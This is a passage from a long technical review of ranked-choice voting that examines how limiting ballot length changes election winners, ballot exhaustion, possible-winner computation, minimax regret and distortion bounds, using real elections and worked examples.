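| 3 | 1,073 | 96.8% | 34 |
| 4 | 926 | 98.9% | 10 |
| 5 | 708 | 99.7% | 2 |
| 6 | 418 | 100% | 0 |
| 7 | 213 | 100% | 0 |

The last column is calculated from the percentages and makes the rows comparable, even though each covers a different set of elections. The elections missing from a row have too few candidates for that limit to matter, so their winner stays the same. Across all 1,171 elections, a single vote changes the winner in 23.9%, a two-place ballot in 10.0%, a three-place ballot in 2.9% and a four-place ballot in 0.9%. The improvement with longer ballots therefore doesn't come from elections with few candidates dropping out of the sample.

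Changes at longer lengths are very rare. An unusual one occurs in the 2012 election in Ward 3 of North Ayrshire, Scotland, which had eleven candidates. John Ferguson wins the one-seat count at every ballot length except nine, where Joe Cullinane wins.

In 864 of the elections, the same candidate wins at every ballot length. Another 293 have two different winners depending on the length, and 14 have three, so ballot length affects the winner in 26% of elections. In 280 of those 307 elections, the single vote elects a different candidate than the longest ballot does. In the other 27, the single vote and the longest ballot elect the same candidate, but some length in between elects a different one.

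All 14 elections that had three different winners depending on ballot length had at least six candidates, and in each of them one of the three won only on single-vote ballots. No election in the collection had more than two different winners across ballots with two or more places, although the theorems allow many more.

The small resamples that Dickerson and colleagues drew make a few more winners possible. For 308 elections, none of the 1,000 resamples had more than one winner. The most winners in any resample was two for 546 elections, three for 297 and four for 20. Only 62 of more than a million resamples with five or more candidates had four winners.

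### Three single-seat races

Only 132 of the elections really filled a single seat. In 129 of them, any ballot with at least two places elects the same candidate as the longest one. These are the other three, all from 2021:

| Election | Candidates | Winner on shorter ballots | Winner on longer ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Council, District 50, Republican primary | 5 | Kepi (1–2 places) | Carr (3–4 places) |
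| Isle of Bute, council by-election | 5 | Findlay (1–3 places) | McCabe (4 places) |
| Partick East/Kelvindale, Glasgow, council by-election | 6 | Bostani (1–2 places) | Brown (3–5 places) |

A three-place limit would have changed the result only on the Isle of Bute. As in the hundred-voter example with A, B and C, the finalists there would have been the same with three places as with four, but McCabe needed fourth choices to overtake Findlay. In New York, where voters could rank all five candidates, Carr would still have won under Minneapolis's three-place limit, but not under a two-place limit.

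Single-seat results were also steadier under resampling. Only ten of the 132 elections produced three different winners in any resample, and they did so in 141 of their 10,000 resamples. A 2009 council election in Aspen, Colorado, accounted for 59 of those 141.

### The Condorcet winner

Longer ballots usually help the Condorcet winner. Dickerson and colleagues found no Condorcet winner in 13 elections, and in another 52 the Condorcet winner lost at every ballot length. In the remaining 1,106 elections, the Condorcet winner won 77.2% of the time when voters cast a single vote, 90.2% when they could rank two candidates, 96.9% with three, 98.4% with four, and between 98.5% and 98.8% with more than four.

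In 52 of the 1,158 elections, instant runoff would not have elected the Condorcet winner at any ballot length. Leaving these elections out makes instant runoff look somewhat better than it is. With them included, the longest ballots elected the Condorcet winner in 1,099 elections (94.9%) and failed to in 59, while single votes elected the Condorcet winner in 73.7%.

In the other seven, the Condorcet winner won on some shorter ballot and lost on the longest one. A small invented electorate shows how this can happen:

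| Voters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A | B | C | D |
| 26 | B | A | C | D |
| 24 | C | A | B | D |
| 10 | D | B | A | C |
| 10 | D | C | A | B |

Head to head, A beats B by 64 to 36, C by 66 to 34 and D by 80 to 20. A also wins on single votes, with 30. But if voters rank two or more candidates, D's ballots transfer to B and C, raising them to 36 and 34. That leaves A in last place, so A is eliminated and B wins. The transfers eliminate A before the majorities who prefer A to B and to C can count.

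In 21 elections, the Condorcet winner won at one ballot length, lost at a longer one and won again at an even longer one, as C did in the second hundred-voter electorate. Neither pattern occurred in the single-seat elections. In the single-seat elections where the Condorcet winner could win at some ballot length, that candidate lost four times with two-place ballots, once with three-place ballots and never with longer ones.

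### The PrefLib elections

Tomlinson and colleagues compared the winners at different ballot lengths in 168 elections from PrefLib. The winner depended on ballot length in 42 of them (25%). Of these, 41 had two different winners and one had three. The one with three was an election inside an anonymous organization, with 26 candidates and 104 voters, in which the winner switches back and forth as the ballot gets longer.

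In 14% of the elections whose original ballots had up to five places, two different candidates could win depending on the ballot length. Among elections with longer original ballots, 35% had two or more possible winners. Longer original ballots allow more lengths to be tested, and they usually come with more candidates.

The shorter group includes the 31 elections that already limited voters to three rankings, from San Francisco (14), Oakland (7), Pierce County (4), San Leandro (3), Minneapolis (2) and Berkeley (1). If that limit changed the winner of any of them, these figures don't include the change.

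The collection also includes Burlington's 2009 mayoral election, which Kiss won but Wright would have won if each voter had named only one candidate. With ballots limited to two places, Tomlinson and colleagues found the race so close that a small change in the ballots could have tipped it either way. Their resamples of other elections produced as many as six different winners, but the average for every election was between one and two.

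### Two findings of about a quarter

The 25% and 26% figures are close partly by coincidence. The PrefLib collection includes elections with a first-round majority, which ballot length can't affect, and the three-place ballots hide some possible changes. Both lower its figure. But just over half of its elections come from anonymous organizations, some with only a few voters, and close results are more common in tiny electorates.

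Tomlinson and colleagues stress that shorter ballots could have changed a quarter of the outcomes, while Dickerson and colleagues stress that a limit of three or more rankings rarely changes the winner. These findings are compatible, because in the larger collection the single vote accounts for most of the elections whose winner changes with a shorter ballot. If voters' preferences stayed the same, a city that replaced a long ballot with a single vote would change about one winner in four, compared with about one in thirty if it switched to a top-three ballot.

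In their conclusion, Dickerson and colleagues go further and write that any limit above one place rarely changes the winner. This is harder to accept for two-place ballots, which changed the winner in one election in ten.

### Why real elections change less often than generated ones

In Kilgour and colleagues' randomly generated elections, two-place ballots changed the winner about 20% of the time with four candidates and 40% with six. In real elections with four or more candidates, they changed the winner 10.3% of the time, even though most of those elections had at least six candidates. Of the 218 real elections with exactly six candidates, 153 (70%) had the same winner at every ballot length, compared with about 45% in the spatial simulations.

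Tomlinson and colleagues attribute the difference to front-runners. Real contests usually have only a few, whereas random rankings give every candidate an equal chance. If two candidates are well ahead, most voters who rank three names will include at least one of them, so those ballots stay in the count until the end. Short ballots also do better in the Mallows model when voters agree more, which is consistent with this explanation.

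The gap between real and random electorates would be even wider if Dickerson and colleagues had included elections with a first-round majority. But part of the gap arises because Kilgour and colleagues shortened full rankings, while most Scottish ballots already ranked three or fewer candidates. The 96.8% figure would probably be lower if every voter had ranked every candidate.

It is hard to say how much lower. When Tomlinson and colleagues gave their simulated ballots random lengths, the number of different winners fell only slightly, which suggests that front-runners matter more than voters stopping early. But the random-length ballots ranked about half the candidates on average, and many Scottish voters rank far fewer.

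### What the Scottish wards do to the estimate

The multi-seat elections, nearly all from Scottish wards, tend to be close when counted for one seat, and shorter ballots changed their winners more often. Two-place ballots changed the winner in about 11% of the multi-seat elections with four or more candidates, compared with about 3% of the single-seat ones. With three places, 33 of the 34 changes of winner were in multi-seat elections, as were all 14 cases of three different winners.

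This makes 3% look like a high estimate for a three-place limit in a real single-seat race. But the single-seat elections also had fewer candidates. Most of the American races had three or four, so a three-place limit couldn't have affected them.

The selection rules also excluded the crowded city races where limiting rankings could matter most. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, collected 182 American single-seat elections without a first-round majority. Of these, 79 came from Minneapolis, Oakland and San Francisco, which long allowed only three rankings. Dickerson and colleagues had to leave out three-ranking races with more than four candidates because the ballots didn't record voters' fourth choices. Including the multi-seat wards raises the estimate, while leaving out these races probably lowers it. The data don't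 show which effect is larger.

### How many ballots run out

In those capped elections, researchers can still count the ballots that ran out of ranked candidates. Burnett and Kogan (2015), in *Ballot (and voter) “exhaustion” under Instant Runoff Voting*, examined images of more than 600,000 ballots from four local elections that let voters rank up to three candidates. They found exhaustion rates between 9.6% and 27.1%.

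| Election | Candidates | Exhausted ballots | Share of these that ranked three different candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Leandro mayor, 2010 | 5 | 9.6% | 17.1% |
| Pierce County executive, 2008 | 4 | 10.2% | 0.2% |
| Oakland mayor, 2010 | 10 | 11.6% | 48.5% |
| San Francisco mayor, 2011 | 16 | 27.1% | 60.4% |

The last column separates the two causes of exhaustion. The limit could be responsible when an exhausted ballot ranked three different candidates, since the voter might have ranked more. Other voters left places blank or named the same candidate twice. The limit could explain the exhaustion of about 16% of all ballots in San Francisco and just under 6% in Oakland. In Pierce County, three places were equivalent to a full ranking, and almost 80% of the exhausted ballots named only one candidate.

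Burnett and Kogan doubt that voters who stop early are simply indifferent, because the finalists in all four races differed starkly in ideology. They conclude that a longer ballot would reduce ballot exhaustion but not eliminate it.

Hutchinson and Parry, in *What If Voters Don't Rank All the Candidates?*, report a much lower average. Across more than 300 American single-seat races with three or more candidates, 6.5% of ballots ran out before the final round. Voters choosing to stop early accounted for 4.8 points, limits on how many candidates they could rank for 1.6, and errors for 0.06. Hutchinson works for FairVote, which campaigns for ranked-choice voting, but the figures needn't conflict with Burnett and Kogan's, because an average over many races, some with few candidates, will be lower than the rate in a crowded mayoral contest. Hutchinson and Parry also report that 46% of ballots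 ran out in a 2010 San Francisco supervisors' race with 21 candidates, where voters could rank only three.

New York City's 2021 Democratic mayoral primary had 13 named candidates and let voters rank up to five. The official count, which *Simpler Than You Think* reproduces, ended with 140,202 of 942,031 ballots exhausted (14.9%). If the same people had cast single votes, more of them would have had no say between the top two candidates, since 48% ranked someone else first.

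The rate is higher in Scottish wards, where McCune and Naber found that 27.9% of ballots had run out of choices by the end of the count. But the rate means something different in a multi-seat count, because a ballot that helps elect a candidate leaves most of its value with that candidate and only the surplus moves on. Measured by value, 7.1% of the vote was lost. Only 2.4% of all ballots both ran out and had no winner among their first n choices, where n is the number of seats.

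McCune and Naber repeated the analysis on 477 local elections in New South Wales, Australia, where voters must rank at least half as many candidates as there are seats. There, 20.9% of ballots ran out of ranked candidates, and the loss in value was 6.6%.

### When exhausted ballots could change the winner

A high exhaustion rate doesn't mean that the wrong candidate won. Suppose E ballots have run out by the final and the winner leads by M votes. If all E ballots had expressed a preference between the finalists, the runner-up would have needed more than this share of them:

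1/2 + M / (2E)

If M is larger than E, the share exceeds 100% and the exhausted ballots couldn't have reversed the final. This happens exactly when the winner had more than half of all the ballots. So when a winner is reported to lack a "true majority", exhausted ballots could in principle have reversed the final.

McCune and Naber give the share of such winners as about 52% of American ranked elections without a first-round majority, from work by Graham-Squire and McCune. All four of Burnett and Kogan's winners are in this group, with 43% to 46% of all valid ballots. The share that the runner-up needed varies a great deal, however:

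| Election | Exhausted | Lead in the final | Share the runner-up needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York mayoral primary, 2021 | 140,202 | 7,197 | 53% |
| San Leandro mayor, 2010 | 2,148 | just over 200 | 55% |
| Pierce County executive, 2008 | 30,463 | just over 4,000 | 57% |
| Oakland mayor, 2010 | 13,800 | under 2,000 | up to 57% |
| Alaska, US House, August 2022 | 11,262 | 5,233 | 73% |
| San Francisco mayor, 2011 | 52,665 | almost 30,000 | over 75% |

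San Francisco had the safest winner of the six, even though it had the highest exhaustion rate. San Leandro had one of the lowest rates, but its result depended on about 200 votes. The formula covers only the final round, and fuller ballots could also have changed which candidates reached it. In New York, Kathryn Garcia reached the final round ahead of Maya Wiley by 12,204 votes, when 65,714 ballots were already exhausted.

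Alaska's election shows how to judge whether the needed share is likely. The 11,262 exhausted ballots ranked only Nick Begich, who was eliminated before the final round between Mary Peltola and Sarah Palin. Among Begich's other voters, 27,070 ranked Palin second and 15,478 ranked Peltola second, a split of 64% to 36%. If the exhausted ballots had split the same way, Palin would have gained about 3,070 votes on Peltola and still lost by nearly 2,200. The voters who ranked only Begich may have differed from his other voters, but they would have had to favour Palin considerably more strongly for her to win. They all had room to rank another candidate, so a ballot limit did not cause their ballots to exhaust.

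Burnett and Kogan write that they can't tell from their data whether ballot exhaustion changed the result of any of the four elections they studied. In Oakland, Don Perata led on first choices but lost the final round to Jean Quan. About 6,700 of the exhausted ballots there had used all three places. If those voters alone had been able to rank more candidates, Perata would have needed up to 65% of them to win, which is possible but far from certain.

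*Simpler Than You Think* applies this kind of test to 110 elections: 54 New York council primaries from 2021, 52 Alaska elections from 2024 and four multi-seat races in Portland, Oregon. For each losing candidate, it compares the extra votes needed to win with the number of ballots that had run out when that candidate was eliminated. It estimates how likely those ballots were to supply the votes, using the preferences of voters whose ballots had not run out. Completing the ballots had a realistic chance of changing the outcome in only three of the 110 elections.

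The primary in New York's District 1 shows why the number is so small. Nine candidates ran, and by the time the runner-up, Jenny Low, was eliminated, 18.2% of ballots were exhausted, meaning they ranked no candidate still in the race. Low needed extra votes equal to 17.1% of the ballots to beat Christopher Marte, so at least 94% of the exhausted ballots would have had to go to her.

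## What can be known about the full-ranking winner from short ballots

An election office that collects only top-three ballots can't check whether full rankings would have elected the same candidate, but it can work out which candidates they could have elected. Konczak and Lang introduced the standard terms in 2005. A possible winner is a candidate who wins under at least one way of filling in the missing ranks, and a necessary winner wins under every way.

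### Who could have won

Under the Borda count, fourth place is worth 1 point and fifth place 0, so each of the hundred voters' top-three ballots leaves one point unassigned between the two candidates it omits. A's 27 supporters left out B and C, E's 13 supporters left out A and D, and the other 60 voters left out A and E.

| Candidate | Points on the ballots | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|
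| A | 108 | 181 |
| B | 230 | 257 |
| C | 227 | 254 |
| D | 229 | 242 |
| E | 106 | 166 |

A and E can't win, because B already has 230 points. B and C will end up with 484 points between them, however A's supporters divide their 27 points, so at least one of the two will have 242 or more. D can get at most 242, so D can at best tie for first, and only if all of E's supporters rank D fourth and A's supporters give 12 points to B and 15 to C.

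As in the instant runoff, C wins outright if at least 16 of A's 27 supporters prefer C to B. B wins outright if at least 13 prefer B. If each supporter had chosen between B and C by tossing a coin, B would win about 65% of the time and C about 22%, with a tie in the remaining 13%.

Single votes rule out far less, because any of the five candidates could be the Borda winner if the ballots show only first choices. Even E, with 13 first choices, would get 313 points if everyone else ranked E second, and the remaining points could be spread so that every other candidate scored far lower.

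### When the calculation is hard

The possible winners are easy to find by hand with five candidates, but with many candidates the difficulty depends on the voting rule. Xia and Conitzer (2014), in *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders*, classify the main rules by difficulty for ballots with any kind of gap, including gaps in the middle. "Hard" here means NP-complete for possible winners or coNP-complete for necessary winners. No known method is guaranteed to solve every case of a hard problem in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the election.

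| Rule | Possible winners | Necessary winners |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | easy | easy |
| Borda | hard | easy |
| Maximin | hard | easy |
| Bucklin | hard | easy |
| Copeland | hard | hard |
| Ranked pairs | hard | hard |
| Instant runoff | hard | hard |

Under Borda, it is easier to check whether B is a necessary winner than whether B is a possible winner. The first check takes one rival at a time and fills in every ballot as favourably as possible for that rival against B. If any rival can overtake B this way, B isn't a necessary winner. The second check is harder because it must find one set of completed ballots that keeps every rival at or below B's total, and a point denied to one rival goes to another. Konczak and Lang had thought both problems were easy for all scoring rules, but Xia and Conitzer found a mistake in their proof.

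For some voting rules, checking whether a candidate could win once the rankings are completed is easier when ballots record only the top of a ranking than when they have arbitrary gaps. *Campaigns for Lazy Voters* (Baumeister, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2012) studies rules that give one point to each of a fixed number of top places. If some ballots stop before those places are full, the method first adds the candidate being tested to every ballot with room. It then checks whether the rivals can share the remaining places without any of them finishing above that candidate. This is a standard network-flow problem, which computers solve quickly. With arbitrary gaps, the problem is hard for rules that score two or more places.

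For Borda, Copeland, maximin and instant runoff, the problem remains hard on shortened ballots. But the proof relies on elections in which some voters rank everybody and others rank nobody. Baumeister and colleagues point out that the proof doesn't apply to ballots with a minimum or maximum length, so it doesn't cover elections where everyone ranks exactly three candidates.

The hardness also requires the number of candidates to grow without limit. Xia and Conitzer note that when the number of candidates is fixed and all voters count equally, both problems are easy for any rule whose winner is easy to compute. With five or six candidates, missing information, rather than computational difficulty, limits what the office can determine.

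### Using the candidates' positions

Other information about the voters can fill in some of the missing ranks. In the earlier example of three candidates on a line, B stood between A and C, and the first choices were 35% for A, 25% for B and 40% for C. Suppose the office has only these single votes but knows where the candidates stand. Everyone who voted for A or C must rank B second, so B beats A by 65 to 35 and C by 60 to 40. The office can therefore prove from the single votes that B is the Condorcet winner and the necessary Borda winner, even though B has the fewest first choices.

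This works only if every voter ranks candidates by distance. Shachnai, Shavitt and Wiese (2025), in *Finding Possible Winners in Spatial Voting with Incomplete Information*, study the general problem, in which the candidates' positions are known but each voter's position is known only to lie within some range. When voters and candidates are on a line, a short ballot gives such a range for the voter's position.

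In one dimension, a fast method exists for any scoring rule that gives points to only a fixed number of top places, such as 3, 2 and 1 points for the top three. With two or more dimensions, the problem can be hard even for a rule that gives one point to each of the top three, but the difficulty comes from the number of candidates. With few candidates, the running time grows only moderately with the number of voters. Giving voters different weights makes the problem hard for the Borda rule, even in one dimension with four candidates.

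### Choosing the smallest possible mistake

When short ballots leave two possible winners, somebody still has to be elected. Lu and Boutilier, in *Robust Approximation and Incremental Elicitation in Voting Protocols*, propose the minimax-regret choice, which is the candidate with the lowest maximum regret. A candidate's regret, for one way of completing the ballots, is the winner's score minus that candidate's score. Maximum regret is the largest regret the candidate could have across all completions.

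| Elected | Lowest score | Strongest rival's score | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 230 | 254 (C) | 24 |
| D | 229 | 257 (B) | 28 |
| C | 227 | 257 (B) | 30 |
| A | 108 | 257 (B) | 149 |
| E | 106 | 257 (B) | 151 |

The cautious choice is B, but the full rankings elect C. They are the worst case for B, since all 27 of A's supporters prefer C, and B falls short by the full 24 points. This can't be seen from the short ballots. Among the 73 voters who ranked both B and C, B leads by 38 to 35, so assuming that the others split the same way would also mean choosing B.

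D comes second in the table, ahead of C, even though D can't win outright and C can. A candidate with no chance at all can even have the lowest maximum regret. *Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates* (Bentert and Skowron, 2019) gives an example with five candidates and a rule that awards 3 points for first place, 1 each for second, third and fourth, and 0 for last. Four voters cast the two-place ballots WV, XV, YV and ZV.

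V gets 4 points however the voters would have continued. Each of the others has 3 points so far and could reach 6, so V's maximum regret is 2, compared with 3 for each of them. But V always loses, because there are only four last places and at least two of W, X, Y and Z must therefore finish with 5 points or more. Lu and Boutilier accept choosing a candidate who cannot win, because a possible winner may also end up with a very poor score.

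Minimax regret is also easier to compute than the list of possible winners. For Borda, the calculation can treat each pair of candidates separately and complete each ballot separately, favouring one of the pair over the other as much as possible. If a candidate's maximum regret is zero, that candidate is certain to win or tie for first.

### How large the loss can be

B's 230 points and C's 254 differ by a factor of about 1.10. Ayadi and colleagues worked out how large this factor can get. For the Borda count with zero points for unranked candidates and k of at least 2, the full-ranking winner's score can be as much as

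k/(m−1) + 2m(m−k−1) / (k(2m−k−1))

times the full score of the candidate whom the short ballots elect. The formula also happens to hold for single votes, where it simplifies to m−1.

| Candidates | Single vote | Top two | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.00 | 1.93 | 1.31 |
| 12 | 11.00 | 5.32 | 3.47 |

The construction behind the bound needs 120 voters for five candidates and top-three ballots. X and Y each come first on 54 ballots, followed by two of the other three candidates, with every order equally common. The remaining 12 ballots rank only those three, again with every order equally common. All five candidates then have 216 points, and a tie-break elects X. If every voter who left X out would have ranked X last, and every voter who left Y out would have ranked Y fourth, then under full rankings X stays on 216 points while Y gains 66 and reaches 282, 1.31 times as many.

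A different tie-break wouldn't help, because whichever candidate the office picks could be last on every ballot that omits them. Bentert and Skowron prove more generally that no other way of using top-k ballots can guarantee a smaller loss for scoring rules such as Borda. Giving each omitted candidate the average of the missing points can do slightly worse than giving them zero, with a factor of at least 1.33 for five candidates and 3.67 for twelve.

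The worst cases are much worse for rules based on one-to-one contests. Under maximin, which elects the candidate whose lowest vote total in any contest is highest, the factor can be as large as m−k. For top-three ballots, this is 2 with five candidates and 9 with twelve. Five voters who cast the ballots PQR, QRS, RST, STP and TPQ are enough to produce a factor of 2. The candidates are in identical positions, so the same argument applies whichever one wins. Suppose Q is elected. If the third voter prefers P to Q, only one of the five voters prefers Q to P, so Q's lowest total is 1. If the second voter also prefers P to T, P's lowest total is 2, twice as high as Q's.

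 It reaches 2 if the second voter, who left out both P and T, prefers P to T.

Ayadi and colleagues give an upper limit of m−k+1 for maximin, but they assume in their proof that at most m−k voters rank neither candidate in a contest. That may not hold in a large electorate. Bentert and Skowron give a limit of m−k/2 for any number of voters, and they prove that no other way of using the ballots can guarantee a factor below m−k.

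Under Copeland's rule, which counts contests won, the short-ballot winner can lose every contest on the full rankings. Suppose there are five candidates and 62 voters. Sixty of the voters each cast a different one of the 60 possible top-three ballots, and the other two cast PQR. On these ballots P beats every rival by two votes and wins. But for each rival, six ballots omit both that rival and P. If every voter who omitted P ranks P last, P loses every contest by 33 to 29 and is the Condorcet loser. If every voter who omitted Q ranks Q fourth, Q wins every contest and is the Condorcet winner.

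These are constructed examples, and typical losses were far smaller in the earlier tests of the same rules. Ayadi and colleagues also argue that the ratio means less for maximin and Copeland than for Borda, whose scores economists often treat as a measure of voters' overall welfare.

### How many places random voters need to rank

Filmus and Oren (2014), in *Efficient voting via the top-k elicitation scheme*, asked how long ballots must be to identify the full-ranking winner with high probability, given enough voters. For impartial culture, they found a nearly exact threshold for this length under scoring rules such as Borda. Ayadi and colleagues report that Filmus and Oren's experiments gave accurate results with fairly short ballots.

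In the earlier tests under impartial culture, success rates followed how much of the variance between places a short ballot kept. For the averaged Borda count, the share lost is

(m−k)((m−k)² − 1) / (m(m² − 1)),

which is close to (1 − k/m)³ in large fields. Top-three ballots lose 5% of the variance with five candidates, 42% with twelve and 61% with twenty. Keeping the loss to 5% takes 8 places with twelve candidates and 13 with twenty, so the ballot has to grow roughly in step with the field.

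Longer ballots can also protect against a candidate dropping out. *Efficient vote elicitation under candidate uncertainty*, by Oren, Filmus and Boutilier, derives the ballot lengths needed for plurality and Borda when some candidates may turn out to be unavailable. Even plurality then needs more than one name per ballot. If each candidate independently has a one-in-ten chance of dropping out, a single-vote ballot has a one-in-ten chance of naming no available candidate, compared with one in a thousand for a top-three ballot.

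### Loss of welfare

Borda scores are only a rough guide to how well a winner suits the voters. Research on distortion measures welfare directly, by assuming that voters and candidates have positions in some space and that voters are worse off the farther they are from the winner. A candidate's distortion is their total distance from all voters divided by the smallest such total for any candidate, calculated for the positions that fit the ballots and make this ratio largest.

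Even two voters and two candidates can produce a distortion of 3. One voter prefers X, the other prefers Y, and the rule elects X. Y's supporter might stand where Y does, while X's supporter might be halfway between the candidates. If the candidates are 2 miles apart, the voters' distances from X total 2 + 1 = 3 miles, and their distances from Y total 0 + 1 = 1 mile.

No rule that picks a winner without a lottery can guarantee less than 3, and with full rankings some rules achieve it. With single votes, the best guarantee is 2m−1, which plurality provides. Sun and Zhu (2026), in *Deterministic Metric Distortion of Top-2 Voting*, found the exact figures for two-place ballots:

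| Candidates | Single vote | Top two | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 3.83 | 3 |
| 5 | 9 | 4.12 | 3 |
| 6 | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| 12 | 23 | 11 | 3 |

With six or more candidates, the figure for two-place ballots is m−1. A simple rule achieves this by electing any candidate with at least half the first choices or, if there is none, the candidate named on the most ballots.

Nobody has found the best possible distortion guarantee for top-three ballots. When voters rank k of m candidates, no rule can guarantee distortion below 2m/k − 1, which is 7 for top-three ballots with twelve candidates. *Metric-Distortion Bounds under Limited Information* (Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos, 2021) describes a rule that guarantees at most 6m/k + 1, but that is 25 in this case, which is worse than plurality. Ignoring the third choices and using the two-place rule guarantees 11. The best guarantee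 with twelve candidates is therefore between 7 and 11. With five candidates, it is between 3 and 4.12.

Sun and Zhu also give a formula for a particular set of ballots with one or two places. Let t be the share of ballots that name candidate w, f(c) the share that rank c first, and p(w, c) the share that place w above c. The distortion of electing w is

1 + 2 × the larger of (1 − t)/t and the highest value of (1 − p(w, c))/(1 − f(c)) over all rivals c.

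The first term covers the case where all the rivals stand together, along with every voter who left w out, while the voters who named w are halfway between. The second covers the case where one rival is much better placed than everyone else. For the hundred voters, the formula gives:

| Elected | Single votes | Two-place ballots |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| B | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| C | 8.1 | 2.7 |
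| D | 13.3 | 3.9 |
| E | 14.4 | 14.4 |

When each ballot names only one candidate, A is the safest choice by this measure, even though 73 voters rank A last. Adding a second choice to each ballot makes B and C much safer than A, with little difference between the two.

Longer ballots look less valuable if voters have utilities instead of positions, with each voter's utilities adding up to 1. The plurality winner has at least n/m first choices, each worth at least 1/m, so its total utility is at least n/m². No candidate's total can exceed n, so the best candidate's total is at most m² times the plurality winner's. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) reports that no rule without a lottery can guarantee a factor of lower order than m², whatever the length of the ballot. It also shows that any rule with a limit on this kind of loss has a distance-based distortion of at least the order of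 m−k+1.

### Asking about random candidates

Bentert and Skowron compared top-k ballots, on which voters rank their k favourite candidates, with ballots that ask each voter to rank k candidates drawn at random.

Comparisons between random pairs of candidates are enough to recover Borda scores on average. A voter gives each candidate one Borda point for every rival ranked below them, up to a maximum of m−1 points with m candidates. Dividing a candidate's points by m−1 gives their chance of beating a random rival on that ballot. Across all voters, the share of comparisons a candidate wins therefore estimates their share of the maximum Borda score. For the hundred voters, the expected shares are 63.5% for C, 60.5% for D, 57.5% for B, 41.5% for E and 27% for A. C has the highest expected share but does not win with top-three ballots.

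If each of the hundred voters compares one pair, each candidate appears in only about 40 comparisons, so chance can easily hide C's three-point lead over D. Detecting that lead reliably would take several thousand voters with the same mix of opinions. Bentert and Skowron suggest that about 72,000 voters could estimate a winner's score to within 1% with 99.9% confidence in a field of 21, but this seems much too low. Each candidate would appear in fewer than 7,000 comparisons, and the typical error would be about 1.2% for a candidate who wins half of them. Reaching the stated accuracy would take about a million voters.

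Picking a good winner takes fewer voters than measuring scores precisely. Bentert and Skowron simulated elections with 50 candidates, up to 1,000 voters and ballots of 2, 5 or 8 names, and compared the chosen candidate's score under full rankings with the highest score any candidate had. For Borda, random ballots did much better than top-k ballots when voters and candidates were on a line or voters came from a mixture of three Mallows groups. Top-k ballots did better under impartial culture and when all single-peaked rankings were equally likely. With a few hundred voters, random ballots gave good results in every model.

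One likely reason for the result on the line is that a voter's top few candidates are all close together. Two-place ballots from 50 candidates show who wins each small neighbourhood but give little information about how the centre compares with the extremes. With random pairs, voters often compare candidates from distant parts of the line.

Under maximin, top-k ballots usually did better than random ballots, although they did much worse on the line, so these results don't support Bentert and Skowron's conclusion that random ballots are usually better. Random ballots needed about eight names and a thousand voters to do well. Random pairs can't recover scoring rules other than Borda, since they can't show, for example, which candidate a voter ranked first. In a public election, many voters would receive a random ballot without their favourite on it, which they might find hard to accept.

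### Asking again where it matters

The office could also go back to some of the voters and ask for their fourth choices. In the hundred-voter election, only the fourth choices of A's supporters can decide between B and C. Once 16 of them have named C, C has 243 points, while B can reach at most 241 and D at most 242. C is then certain to win, and the office does not need to ask the other 84 voters.

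Lu and Boutilier's method automates this. It finds the current minimax-regret choice and its strongest rival, then asks the voter whose answer could most reduce the possible gap between them. It repeats this until the maximum regret is zero, or small enough to accept. They tested it under the Borda count on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and on the 3,662 complete Dublin North ballots, and counted how many places the average voter had to reveal before the winner was certain:

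| Method | Sushi (10 options) | Dublin North (12 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions | 3.40 | 5.47 |
| Everyone's next choice in turn | 4.18 | 6.91 |
| Random voter's next choice | 5.50 | 8.38 |

If every voter in Dublin North ranked the same number of candidates, proving who won would take almost seven places per ballot. Yet in tests by Ayadi and colleagues that drew on the same ballots, top-three ballots almost always gave the right winner in large samples, so ballots can be long enough to identify the winner correctly but much too short to rule out everyone else.

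Voters can also compare two candidates at a time. Determining the winner of the Dublin North election took 18.57 questions per voter when the comparisons were targeted and about 31 when they were chosen at random. With targeted comparisons, maximum regret fell to 18% of its starting value after only 5.82 questions per voter. The method suits online polls and small groups better than public elections, because each question depends on earlier answers and the organizer must be able to contact particular voters again.

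## When voters shorten or change their own ballots

The comparisons so far assume that every voter has a ranking and that a short ballot records the top of it. But many voters stop ranking while they still have places left, and some adapt to the rules by leaving off a rival they quite like or by abandoning a favourite who has little chance of winning.

### Where voters stop

As in the Scottish wards, most voters elsewhere stop before ranking everyone. *Simulating Single Transferable Voting for the Colorado House of Representatives* (2026) reports that fewer than 4% of voters submitted a complete ranking in council elections in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between 2007 and 2017. Cambridge fills nine seats from a long list of candidates, so a complete ranking is long. *Preferences on Ranked-Choice Ballots* (Duricy, 2023) cites 17 ranked elections that Kilgour and colleagues examined. In the election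 with the fullest ballots, the average voter ranked just over 80% of the candidates.

Many voters shorten their ballots even when there are few candidates to rank. In competitive American races with four candidates, about 34% of voters rank only one and another 20% rank two, according to the rates used in *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*.

Researchers offer several explanations for why voters leave candidates unranked, and each implies something different about the missing ranks. Duricy's model treats the unranked candidates as equally good to the voter. If so, the short ballot omits none of the voter's preferences. A voter may instead refuse to rank candidates they find unacceptable, as a protest or because ranking them feels like support, even though they think one is worse than another.

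Other voters don't know enough to keep ranking. *Simpler Than You Think* cites work by Simmons and Waterbury, who found that ranked ballots seem to make voters less certain how to choose, and that some voters appear to be neither sincere nor strategic. Some voters may see no point in ranking more candidates. McCune and Wilson observe that single-name ballots are much more common when one candidate has a strong majority, presumably because that candidate's supporters know nobody else can win. *Partially Informed Elections* (2023) gives tactics as another reason, since a short ballot can sometimes get a voter a better result.

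Even the order in which voters see the candidates could matter. In the model of *Anchor-proofness in Voting with Ranked Ballots*, voters see the options one at a time and keep an option only if it is acceptable and better than everything they have seen so far. Take a voter who prefers A to B and B to C, and accepts all three:

| Order shown | Ballot |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | A |
| C, B, A | A B C |
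| C, A, B | A C |

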